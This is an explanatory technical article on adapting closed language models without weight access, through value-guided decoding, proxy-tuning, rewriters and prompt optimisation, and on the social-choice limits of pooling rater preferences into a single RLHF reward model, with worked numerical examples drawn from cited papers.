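
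### Why owners restrict access

In an email to developers, OpenAI said it was ending fine-tuning because newer models reduce the need for it, according to a summary by the software company Tessl. That is a change from 2025, when an OpenAI report for businesses compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

The argument is plausible for tasks where customers used fine-tuning mainly to make up for a weak model. It is less convincing for tasks that depend on private knowledge or unusual preferences, because a more capable model doesn't automatically have that information. Customers can put much of it in the prompt, but the model then has to process it with every request.

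Cost is another likely reason, though the customer who suggested it in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* gave no evidence. At two bytes per weight, separate copies of a 100-billion-parameter model for 1,000 customers would take up 200 terabytes. Adapters with 1% as many weights would take up only 2 terabytes, but the owner would still have to run the training platform, support its users and keep old base models available for customers who have tuned them.

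Owners also want to prevent copying. A competitor can train its own model to imitate a closed one, and log-probabilities make each request more useful because they show how likely the model was to choose other tokens, not just which one it chose. A training service reveals less because the owner keeps the tuned weights. This may be one reason Google can offer RL tuning for Gemini.

Finally, an owner may worry that a customer's training will weaken the safeguards built into the model.

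### Access by provider

The table gives the highest grade of access for each group of models, according to documentation from 2026. The entry for Gemini dates from June.

| Provider | Models | Highest grade | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Text only | No custom temperature |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Log-probabilities | Only with reasoning switched off |
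| OpenAI | o4-mini | Training service | Closed to new customers in May 2026; model shutdown scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Training service | Beta API; tuned answers cost 1.5 times as much |
| AWS | Amazon's Nova | Training service | Selected models only |
| AWS | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B | Weights | The weights are public; AWS also offers hosted RL training |
| Crusoe, Snowflake | Various open-weight models | Weights | Crusoe returns the tuned weights; Snowflake supports RL and custom training loops |

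## Adapting a closed model without changing its weights

Customers who cannot train a closed model can still change the answers they get from it. They can reweight its token probabilities during generation, choose among partial answers, rewrite finished answers or improve the prompt. Most of these methods rely on a second, much smaller model that the customer trains and runs. Methods that need log-probabilities from the API don't work with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which returns only text.

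### Value augmented sampling

The method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* keeps the model frozen and puts all the learning into a separate value function. It has four steps:

1. The customer samples answers from the frozen model, and a reward model or a checker scores each one.
2. The customer trains the value function on these answers. It reads a prompt and a partly written answer, and predicts the average reward if the frozen model finishes that answer.
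3. When a user asks a question, the frozen model supplies the probabilities of its $k$ most likely next tokens. The value function scores the text so far with each of these tokens added.
4. A program multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its scaled value, draws one token from the result, and returns to step 3.

If $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $y_{\le t}$ is that text with the candidate token $y_t$ added, the new probabilities are

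$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,s\,V(x,\, y_{\le t})}$$

Here $V$ is the estimated value and $s$ is a scale that replaces $1/\beta$ in the earlier formulas. The customer can change $s$ at any time without retraining. Unlike PPO's value function, $V$ has a fixed target.

Suppose the model has written "The sky looks blue because" and $k = 3$. The token "it" has a low value because the model often continues with "it reflects the sea". With $s = 2$, the choice changes as follows:

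| Next token | Frozen model | Estimated value | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 45% | 0.4 | 2.23 | 21% |
| "sunlight" | 30% | 1.2 | 11.02 | 70% |
| "it" | 15% | −0.1 | 0.82 | 3% |
| All others | 10% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 6% |

Tokens outside the top $k$ get the average value of the scored tokens, here 0.5. Otherwise, the arbitrary zero point of the rewards would affect how likely the unscored tokens are. The group found that omitting this step made results considerably worse.

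Scoring every token in Llama 2's vocabulary would take about 32,000 runs of the value function per step. The group also tried networks that output a value for every token in a single run, but these did worse. Rare tokens hardly appear in the training data, so their estimated values can be almost arbitrary. In a test on concise summaries, $k = 10$ and $k = 20$ worked at least as well as 100 or 200.

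### How it differs from the exact optimum

The paper claims that this formula solves the KL-constrained RL problem exactly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show that it doesn't. The correct weight follows from the closed-form solution for whole answers. Adding up the ideal probabilities of all answers that begin with the same text gives

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,s\,r(x,y)} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

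where the average is over the frozen model's possible ways of finishing the answer. The exact optimum averages the exponentiated reward, while value augmented sampling exponentiates the average reward. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and another always leads to 0.5. With $s = 2$:

| Token | Average reward | Value augmented sampling | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
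| Leads to 0 or 1 | 0.5 | $e^{2 \times 0.5} = 2.72$ | $(e^0 + e^2)/2 = 4.19$ |
| Leads to 0.5 | 0.5 | $e^{2 \times 0.5} = 2.72$ | $e^{2 \times 0.5} = 2.72$ |

If the frozen model gives both tokens the same probability, value augmented sampling picks each half the time, but the optimal policy picks the uncertain one 61% of the time. They differ because the value function estimates the reward the frozen model would get by finishing the answer alone, but the method keeps steering the model. After the uncertain token, it would reach the reward of 1 in 88% of cases.

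The paper's proof doesn't account for this because it optimises each token choice separately, without including its effect on later ones. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). They prove that the formula is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, and note that this objective is more restrictive than RLHF's.

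In this example, the error lowers the average reward minus the KL penalty only slightly, from 0.620 at the optimum to 0.608 with value augmented sampling. For small $s$, the exact weight exceeds the approximate one by a factor of roughly $e^{s^2 \mathrm{Var}(r)/2}$, so the error grows with the scale $s$ and the variance of the final reward.

It can become severe when good answers are rare. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one branch always earns a reward of 0.1, and the other earns a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second branch averages only 0.05, so value augmented sampling avoids it more and more as $s$ increases, and its reward approaches 0.1. The exact optimum instead moves to the second branch and approaches a reward of 1. If the frozen model takes each branch half the time, best-of-128 would find the reward of 1 in 96% of cases, because it searches over complete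 answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method, Q♯, with controlled decoding, which they treat as the same baseline as value augmented sampling. Q♯ learns the distribution of final rewards and uses the exact formula. A value function with 1 billion parameters steered models with 8 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Frozen model | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
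|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯'s accuracy was at most 2.2 points higher than controlled decoding's, but its KL divergence from the frozen model was less than half as large. Its exponential formula probably explains part of the difference in KL. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another 90% of the time. With $s = 10$, the setting Zhou and colleagues used for Q♯, controlled decoding raises the second token's probability relative to the first by a factor of 2.7, and the exponential formula raises it by a factor of only 1.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the formula, because Q♯ also had a different training loss and a second round of training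 on answers it had helped to write. In separate tests, each of these changes raised accuracy by between 0.9 and 2 points.

The approximation made little difference on another task, in which the model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training had taught it to pick the first step at random. REINFORCE did not correct this, and accuracy stayed at or below chance, but Q♯ and controlled decoding both raised it to nearly 100%. Steering a frozen model can therefore sometimes fix an error that changing its weights with RL does not.

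The approximate formula lets a customer train a separate value function for each reward and add their outputs later, because the average of a sum of rewards is the sum of their averages. The exact weights don't combine this way when the rewards are correlated.

### Teaching GPT-3.5 to use a search tool

In a test of value augmented sampling on a closed model, researchers taught GPT-3.5 to use a home-search service. The prompt described functions for setting details such as location, price and number of bedrooms, and the model had to write the correct calls for a user's request. The researchers collected GPT-3.5's answers to 8,000 requests, marked each as a success or a failure, and used them to train a value function with 1 billion parameters. To choose each token, they took the top five log-probabilities from OpenAI's API, added the value function's scaled outputs and picked the token with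 the highest total.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With value augmented sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Function descriptions only | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Descriptions and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

With the worked example in the prompt, the value function eliminated more than half of the remaining failures. It helped less without the example, perhaps because the right token was less often among GPT-3.5's top five. Adding the example to the prompt gave a 45-point gain, about four times the gain from the value function without the example.

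These results show that a customer can raise a closed model's reward without access to its weights, but not that this is the best method. The table leaves out best-of-N and OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which already supported GPT-3.5. With the worked example, a perfect selector choosing between two attempts could have reached up to 86%, though a real selector would make mistakes.

Token-by-token steering also requires an API that can continue a partly written answer. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, found that the version of GPT-3.5 they used always started a new turn, so they could steer only one-token answers. The description of the home-search experiment doesn't cover how the group dealt with this. One workaround is to paste the partial answer into the prompt and request one token at a time. For an 800-token prompt and a 60-token answer, the customer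 would send about 50,000 input tokens instead of 800.

OpenAI listed the remaining GPT-3.5 versions for shutdown in September and October 2026. When a model is retired, a customer may be able to keep the value function, because it takes text as input and does not depend on the frozen model's internals. When Mudgal and colleagues moved theirs from the smallest PaLM 2 model to two larger ones without retraining, it performed about as well as best-of-N on the new models. The replacement model still has to return log-probabilities, which OpenAI's newest models do only with reasoning switched off, if at all.

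### The computation compared with best-of-N

Let $m$ be the computation the frozen model needs per token and $n$ the computation the scorer needs. For answers of the same length, the relative costs are

$$\text{guided decoding: } m + kn \qquad\qquad \text{best-of-}N\text{: } N(m + n)$$

For a 7-billion-parameter model, a 1-billion-parameter scorer, $k = 20$ and $N = 128$, guided decoding takes $7 + 20 = 27$ units of compute, while best-of-128 takes $128 \times 8 = 1{,}024$, about 38 times as much. Guided decoding still takes nearly four times as much compute as generating one ordinary answer, which takes 7 units.

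This comparison overstates guided decoding's advantage, because the 1-billion-parameter scorer did not match best-of-128. In dialogue, its answers beat the base model's in 68% of comparisons, a lower rate than with a larger scorer. The summarisation results that came close to best-of-128 used a 7-billion-parameter value function, which raises the compute to $7 + 20 \times 7 = 147$ units. Best-of-128 used a 0.78-billion-parameter reward model and needed about 996 units. Guided decoding therefore reduced compute about sevenfold at similar quality, in line with the group's own estimate of at least sixfold.

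The measured difference in speed was smaller still. On one GPU, guided decoding with $k = 20$ was about 4.4 times faster than best-of-128, not counting the time best-of-128 needs for scoring. The difference was probably smaller partly because a GPU can generate many complete answers in parallel, whereas guided decoding must score each token before moving on to the next.

### Choosing among blocks of text

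Mudgal and colleagues also describe a version of controlled decoding that needs no log-probabilities. The frozen model writes $K$ continuations of, say, 32 tokens each. The value function scores them, the program keeps the best one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This is best-of-N applied to short blocks. Users can start reading after the first block, whereas with best-of-N they have to wait until all the answers are finished.

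Choosing after each block instead of once among complete answers can save many samples. If an answer has four blocks and each is equally likely to be good or bad, only one complete answer in 16 is good throughout. Best-of-6 finds such an answer 32% of the time. Choosing the best of six continuations for every block finds one 94% of the time, as long as the value function scores good blocks above bad ones.

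In experiments where the reward was the length of the answer, the blockwise method with six continuations per block matched best-of-50 at the same KL. But it fell short of best-of-N when a larger PaLM 2 model judged summaries, or the helpfulness and harmlessness of dialogue. Quality is harder to judge from a partial answer than length is. On the dialogue data, the value functions agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

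Token-by-token steering improved dialogue only slightly in these experiments, but value augmented sampling roughly matched best-of-128 on the same kind of data. The base models, judges and training methods differed, and the 7-billion-parameter value function may have been more accurate. Whether guided decoding can replace best-of-N seems to depend mainly on how well its value function predicts final quality.

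### Borrowing a small model's training

Proxy-tuning, the method Liu and colleagues introduced, needs no value function. The customer takes a small open-weight model, trains a copy of it, and applies the difference between the two to the large model:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small,\,tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{small}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

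Suppose training raised the small model's probability for "sunlight" from 10% to 40% and lowered "it" from 20% to 5%. The method then multiplies the large model's 30% for "sunlight" by 4 and divides its 15% for "it" by 4, so the odds of "sunlight" over "it" rise from 2:1 to 32:1. Any training method, including RL, can produce the tuned copy of the small model.

Liu and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 70B with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models. Meta, Llama's developer, had trained the chat models with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Averaged over five tests, this closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's own 70B chat model, but the tests differed widely:

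| Test | 70B base | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, informative and true answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning nearly matched the chat model at following instructions and beat it on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. On mathematics, it closed only about half the gap to the chat model. On a specialised programming task, the steered 70B model scored 70.7%, barely above the small tuned model's 68.9% and far below the 89.2% of a 70B model trained directly for programming.

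The test on GPT-3.5 was much more limited. The combined system chose among four answer letters, and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain was statistically significant, but the small model's training data was unusually relevant because it included news articles that the researchers had retrieved for the test questions.

The standard method requires both small models to use the large model's vocabulary, and it works best with log-probabilities for every token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement by combining the models' predictions byte by byte. It steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, and the result consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. The large model still has to supply probabilities, so the method doesn't work with an API that returns only text.

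### Scoring sentences or rewriting the answer

*BBox-Adapter* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for adapting closed models that return only text. The customer trains a small scorer, with 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters, to tell good answers from the closed model's ordinary output. Each training example contains one good answer and several others, and the loss is lower when the good one scores above the rest. The good answers can come from known solutions, people or another AI model. As training continues, the scorer also learns from answers it helped to select.

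To answer a question, the closed model proposes several next sentences, the scorer keeps the best partial answers, and the closed model continues each one. With three partial answers and three proposals for each, the model writes about nine sentences for every sentence of the final answer. Sun and colleagues report gains of up to 6.77% over the unmodified model. Compared with fine-tuning through the provider's service, training cost 31 times less and answering questions cost 1.84 times less. Those savings depend on the provider's prices at the time.

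They built the method to work with text alone because, by their account, models such as GPT-3.5 no longer returned token probabilities. Liu and colleagues had used GPT-3.5's top five token probabilities in a paper from the month before. Access to log-probabilities can change quickly, so a method that doesn't need them is a safer choice.

A customer can also correct the closed model's finished answers. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and write an improved version. People and larger language models wrote the corrections for about 50,000 training examples. They first trained the models to copy answers unchanged, so that the models would learn to leave good ones alone.

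A single 7-billion-parameter rewriter improved most of the 11 models tested, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. On two sets of safety-related questions, it raised GPT-4's helpfulness score by 17.5% and its harmlessness score by 26.9%. The paper gives the average helpfulness gain across all 11 models as 68.9% in one place and 21.9% in another. The first figure matches the average for tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues, and the second matches the average for the safety-related questions.

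Unlike best-of-N and guided decoding, a rewriter can add text that the closed model would never have written, but it can also introduce errors because a much weaker model writes the final text. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's score fell by 1.2% with the 7-billion-parameter rewriter, and Llama 2 70B's chat model became 6.6% less helpful on one set of safety questions. Ji and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting harms GPT-4's mathematics or programming.

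The resources needed to train a rewriter don't depend on the size of the model whose answers it corrects. Ji and colleagues estimate that adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF would take 22.5 times the training resources of their 7-billion-parameter rewriter. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects each sentence before the large model writes the next, so later sentences build on the corrected text. Like BBox-Adapter, it needs an API that can continue a partial answer.

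### Improving the prompt

The simplest way to adapt a closed model is to change its prompt, as the worked example did for GPT-3.5. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for better prompts. A language model reads records of failed attempts, along with feedback on what went wrong, and proposes new instructions. GEPA tests these on the training tasks and keeps a varied pool of prompts, including ones that do best on only a few tasks.

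The GEPA paper compares its method with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model that both methods could adapt. GEPA scored up to about 20 percentage points higher and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. It can learn more from each attempt because written feedback can explain why the attempt failed, while GRPO learns only from a number. The result is strong evidence for trying prompt optimisation first when attempts are expensive, but it doesn't show that prompt optimisation would still do better than a much longer RL run.

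Liu and colleagues note that carefully written prompts can come close to instruction tuning but tend to be long, which adds computation and leaves less room for the conversation. A prompt also can't give the model an ability it lacks.

### Methods that work with text alone

| Method | What the API must provide | Extra work per answer | Works with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value augmented sampling; token-by-token controlled decoding | Top log-probabilities; continuation of partial answers | $k$ scorer runs per token | No |
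| Proxy-tuning | Log-probabilities, ideally for every token; continuation | Two small-model runs per token | No |
| Blockwise controlled decoding | Text; continuation | $K$ continuations per block | Yes, with continuation |
| BBox-Adapter | Text; continuation | Several candidates per sentence | Yes, with continuation |
| Aligner | Finished text | One rewrite by a small model | Yes |
| Prompt optimisation | Finished text | A longer prompt | Yes |
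| Best-of-N | Finished text | $N$ answers and their scores | Yes |

If an API can't continue a partial answer, a customer can paste the text so far into the prompt and ask the model to carry on. But the model may repeat or rephrase earlier text, and a reasoning model may work through the problem again for every block. Reasoning models also do much of their work in a hidden chain of thought, which the customer can't score or steer. For such models, best-of-N, rewriting and prompt optimisation are the most practical choices, and a customer can combine all three.

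## Whose preferences a single reward model represents

RL fine-tuning, best-of-N and guided decoding all need a way to score answers. When the scores come from human comparisons, someone has to decide whose comparisons to use. The third complaint is that the usual recipe trains a model for an average rater. The argument has four premises:

1. People want different things from the same prompt, and not only because some of them make mistakes.
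2. The developer pools everyone's comparisons and doesn't tell the reward model who made which.
3. The developer fits one score per answer to the pool.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Premises 2 to 4 describe the standard RLHF procedure, while premise 1 is an empirical claim.

"Average rater" is a loose term. Raters and users may want different things, so a model that suits the average rater may not suit the average user. The answer most people prefer may also bring less total benefit than another, because votes don't measure how much each voter cares. And the pooled score doesn't always favour the majority's choice.

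### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose the contractors with a screening test. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the reward model's training data and the contractors wrote the rest, but only the contractors ranked the answers. Most of the time, then, a contractor was judging what a stranger wanted. The training loss also weighted contractors by how many comparisons they made, so one who made 1,000 had ten times the influence of one who made 100.

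*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that two labelers who compared the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time. Random choices would have produced 50% agreement.

That figure doesn't show why they disagreed. If all labelers shared one standard and applied it correctly 83% of the time, two of them would agree in $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 72\%$ of cases. They would also agree 72% of the time if nobody made mistakes but 83% of labelers preferred one summary and 17% preferred the other. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a rise to about 78%.

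The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Much of the disagreement over summaries may therefore come from oversights or unclear criteria, which discussion can resolve. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the researchers were colleagues and some may have given way without being persuaded. Summaries also have a clearer standard of quality than, for example, advice. Surveys of users are better evidence of lasting differences in preference.

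### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer brief answers to detailed ones and gain 1 unit of benefit when they get their preferred kind instead of the other. The other 40% strongly prefer detailed answers and gain 5 units when they get them instead of brief ones. Everyone always picks the kind they prefer, and the raters perfectly represent the users.

Brief answers win 60% of the pooled comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a reward advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. This advantage would be the same whether the minority gained 0.5 or 500, because the comparison data don't reflect the size of the gain.

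Always answering briefly gives users an average gain of $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, and always answering in detail gives them $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. The pooled reward therefore favours the answer with the smaller average gain.

The KL penalty determines how far training exaggerates the majority's preference. If raters favour brief answers 60 to 40 and the base model gives both kinds of answer equally often, the exact RL optimum with a KL weight of $\beta$ has odds of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$ in favour of brief answers. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model answers briefly 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, and it answers briefly 98.3% of the time.

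### Pooled training as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled reward can put the majority's favourite second. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures an answer's average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

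Suppose people ask how to spend a day in Rome, and the candidate answers are a full itinerary (A), a shortlist of sights (B) and a single suggestion (C). Fifty-five percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, itinerary | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.99 |
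| B, shortlist | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| C, one suggestion | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. One score per answer can't reproduce all three win rates. The best fit predicts that raters choose A over B 37% of the time, but 55% did. If the base model is equally likely to give each answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives B 99.5% of the time.

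If the developer leaves C out, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. The trained model then gives A 88% of the time. No rater ranked C first, but including it changed the winner. The outcome therefore depends partly on which losing answers the developer shows the raters.

No rater holds the fitted ranking of B, A, C either. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical" user, a more accurate term than "average rater".

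B is still a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. But the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% who prefer A claim to rank them A, C, B, the Borda counts become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same weakness.

They also show that the Borda count equals an answer's average quantile, where each person's quantile is the share of answers that person likes no more than this one. The average therefore doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer an answer. If an answer is already someone's favourite, making it ten times as valuable to that person doesn't raise its quantile.

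Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. These users' comparisons teach the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford university.

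A majority with strong preferences can also lose. If the 55% who want the itinerary gain far more from it than anyone gains from the shortlist, the itinerary has both majority support and the greatest total benefit, but the pooled reward still ranks the shortlist first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist even when the majority prefers the more beneficial answer in every pair.

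They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling does give the right order if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The itinerary violates this condition because it divides people much more than the shortlist does.

### What noisy choices reveal

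In these examples, everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Real choices are less consistent, and this inconsistency carries information about how much people care. Gölz and colleagues place each user's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a user with benefits $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(b\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

where $b$ sets how reliably choices follow benefits. With $b = 5$, a user picks the better answer 73% of the time if the gap is 0.2, and 99.3% of the time if the gap is 1.

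If people choose this way, the example with brief and detailed answers can have a different result. With gaps of 1 for the majority and 5 for the minority inside $\sigma$, the majority picks brief answers 73% of the time, while the minority picks detailed ones 99% of the time. Brief answers then win only 44% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward favours detailed answers, which also have the greater total benefit.

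Choices are less informative about very strong preferences, because $\sigma$ flattens out. Suppose 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. With $b = 5$, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the rest, even though its average benefit is 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08.

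Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss distortion. It is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the trained model, in the worst case over all possible populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-b}}{1 - e^{-b}}$$

which is about 2.5 for $b = 5$. One method that achieves this bound is Nash learning from human feedback. It doesn't fit a score to each answer. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy the KL limit allows. In the Rome example, it would choose the itinerary.

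Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is always worse than this bound but never exceeds its square, which is about 6.4 for $b = 5$. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $b$. This happens when raters mostly see comparisons with an answer that the base model almost never gives. The other answers' scores then depend mainly on how often each beats that answer, and a tiny group with strong preferences can give a poor answer slightly more of these wins than a better one. The KL limit keeps the trained model from giving the frequently compared answer, so it gives the poor one instead.

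That construction requires a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the base model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. In the usual recipe, raters compare the model's own answers, which should keep the mismatch smaller. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so a bound of 2.5 or 6.4 doesn't mean that real users lose that much.

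### Minority groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a particular group loses under a single reward model. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that chooses brief answers 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose them 10% of the time. The pooled rate is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$, which is 16 percentage points below the majority's rate and 64 points above the minority's.

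Their "impossibility result" generalises this. If $\eta$ is a group's share of the raters and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, the group's shortfall is at least

$$c\,\epsilon\,(1 - \eta)$$

where $c$ depends on the KL weight and on properties of the reward model and the policy. The shortfall is how much lower the pooled model scores on the group's own objective than a model trained for that group alone. The theorem proves that one reward cannot serve distinctive groups perfectly, but the loss can be small.

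To measure the effect, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' shares. This table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters 2:1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance, and at 10:1 it did worse than chance. A developer could easily miss this, because the average accuracy weighted by group size is 69% at 10:1, the same as with equal groups. However, as in AlpacaFarm, simulated raters may be more consistent than people, so real groups may differ less sharply.

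Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group of raters. They alternate between assigning each rater to the reward that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward to its assigned raters. They then train one model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. On one pair of groups, this model beat the untuned Tulu2-7B in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60% judged by the second's. A model trained on a single reward fitted to a 10:1 mix of the two groups' data won 55.1% and 45.1%. The test had only 50 prompts, so these figures are imprecise.

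### Answers that everyone likes less

Pooled training can also overrule a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested it against two standard requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the method ranks the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method produces that ranking.

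They study linear reward models, which add up an answer's features with fixed weights. They proved that such a model can violate both requirements when the developer fits it with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a broad class of similar losses. A small version of their construction uses two features, length and accuracy, measured relative to answer C:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
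|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of raters like both features but care three times as much about accuracy, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want only brevity and rank them C, B, A. Because the two rankings are opposites, the fitted model spaces the three answers' rewards evenly. Length alone produces even spacing, so the model adds 0.27 to the reward per unit of length and gives accuracy no weight.

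Both groups would prefer a near-copy of C that is 0.1 shorter and 0.05 more accurate, the larger group because it is more accurate and the smaller group because it is shorter. But the fitted model scores it lower than C because it is shorter. Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three answers and show that the violation remains after refitting if the copies are close enough. C and its near-copy have almost equal scores, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss, while correcting the mistake would worsen the fit on other pairs.

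A reward model that can give any answer any score doesn't have this problem. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer also does at least as well against every other answer, so it has a higher Borda count. The model still fails the majority requirement, as the Rome example shows.

Real reward models fall somewhere between these cases. Their last layer is linear, but it has thousands of features, and developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the features can adapt. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't show how often a trained reward model's ranking contradicts a unanimous preference.

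They do give a rule that meets both requirements. It ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority vote, as far as a linear reward allows, and never overrules a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the downsides of imposing the two requirements. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) keep the usual loss and propose changing which answers the dataset compares. They treat written principles as the voters, so a violation means that an answer can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

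### How optimisation amplifies the reward

The reward model determines which answer scores higher, but optimisation determines how often the trained model gives that answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers preferred by 51% and 49% of raters. If training maximises the reward without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the trained model always gives the majority's answer. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ and equal base probabilities, the exact optimum gives that answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$.

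The KL penalty also makes the trained model favor answers that the base model already gives often. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the base model's. If 60% of raters prefer brief answers but the base model gives them only 10% of the time, the trained model's odds are $1.5 \times 1/9 = 1/6$, and it answers briefly 14% of the time. In the extreme case, the base model almost never gives one of the answers, so the trained model almost never does either. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and it can happen even if the reward model represents everyone's comparisons perfectly.

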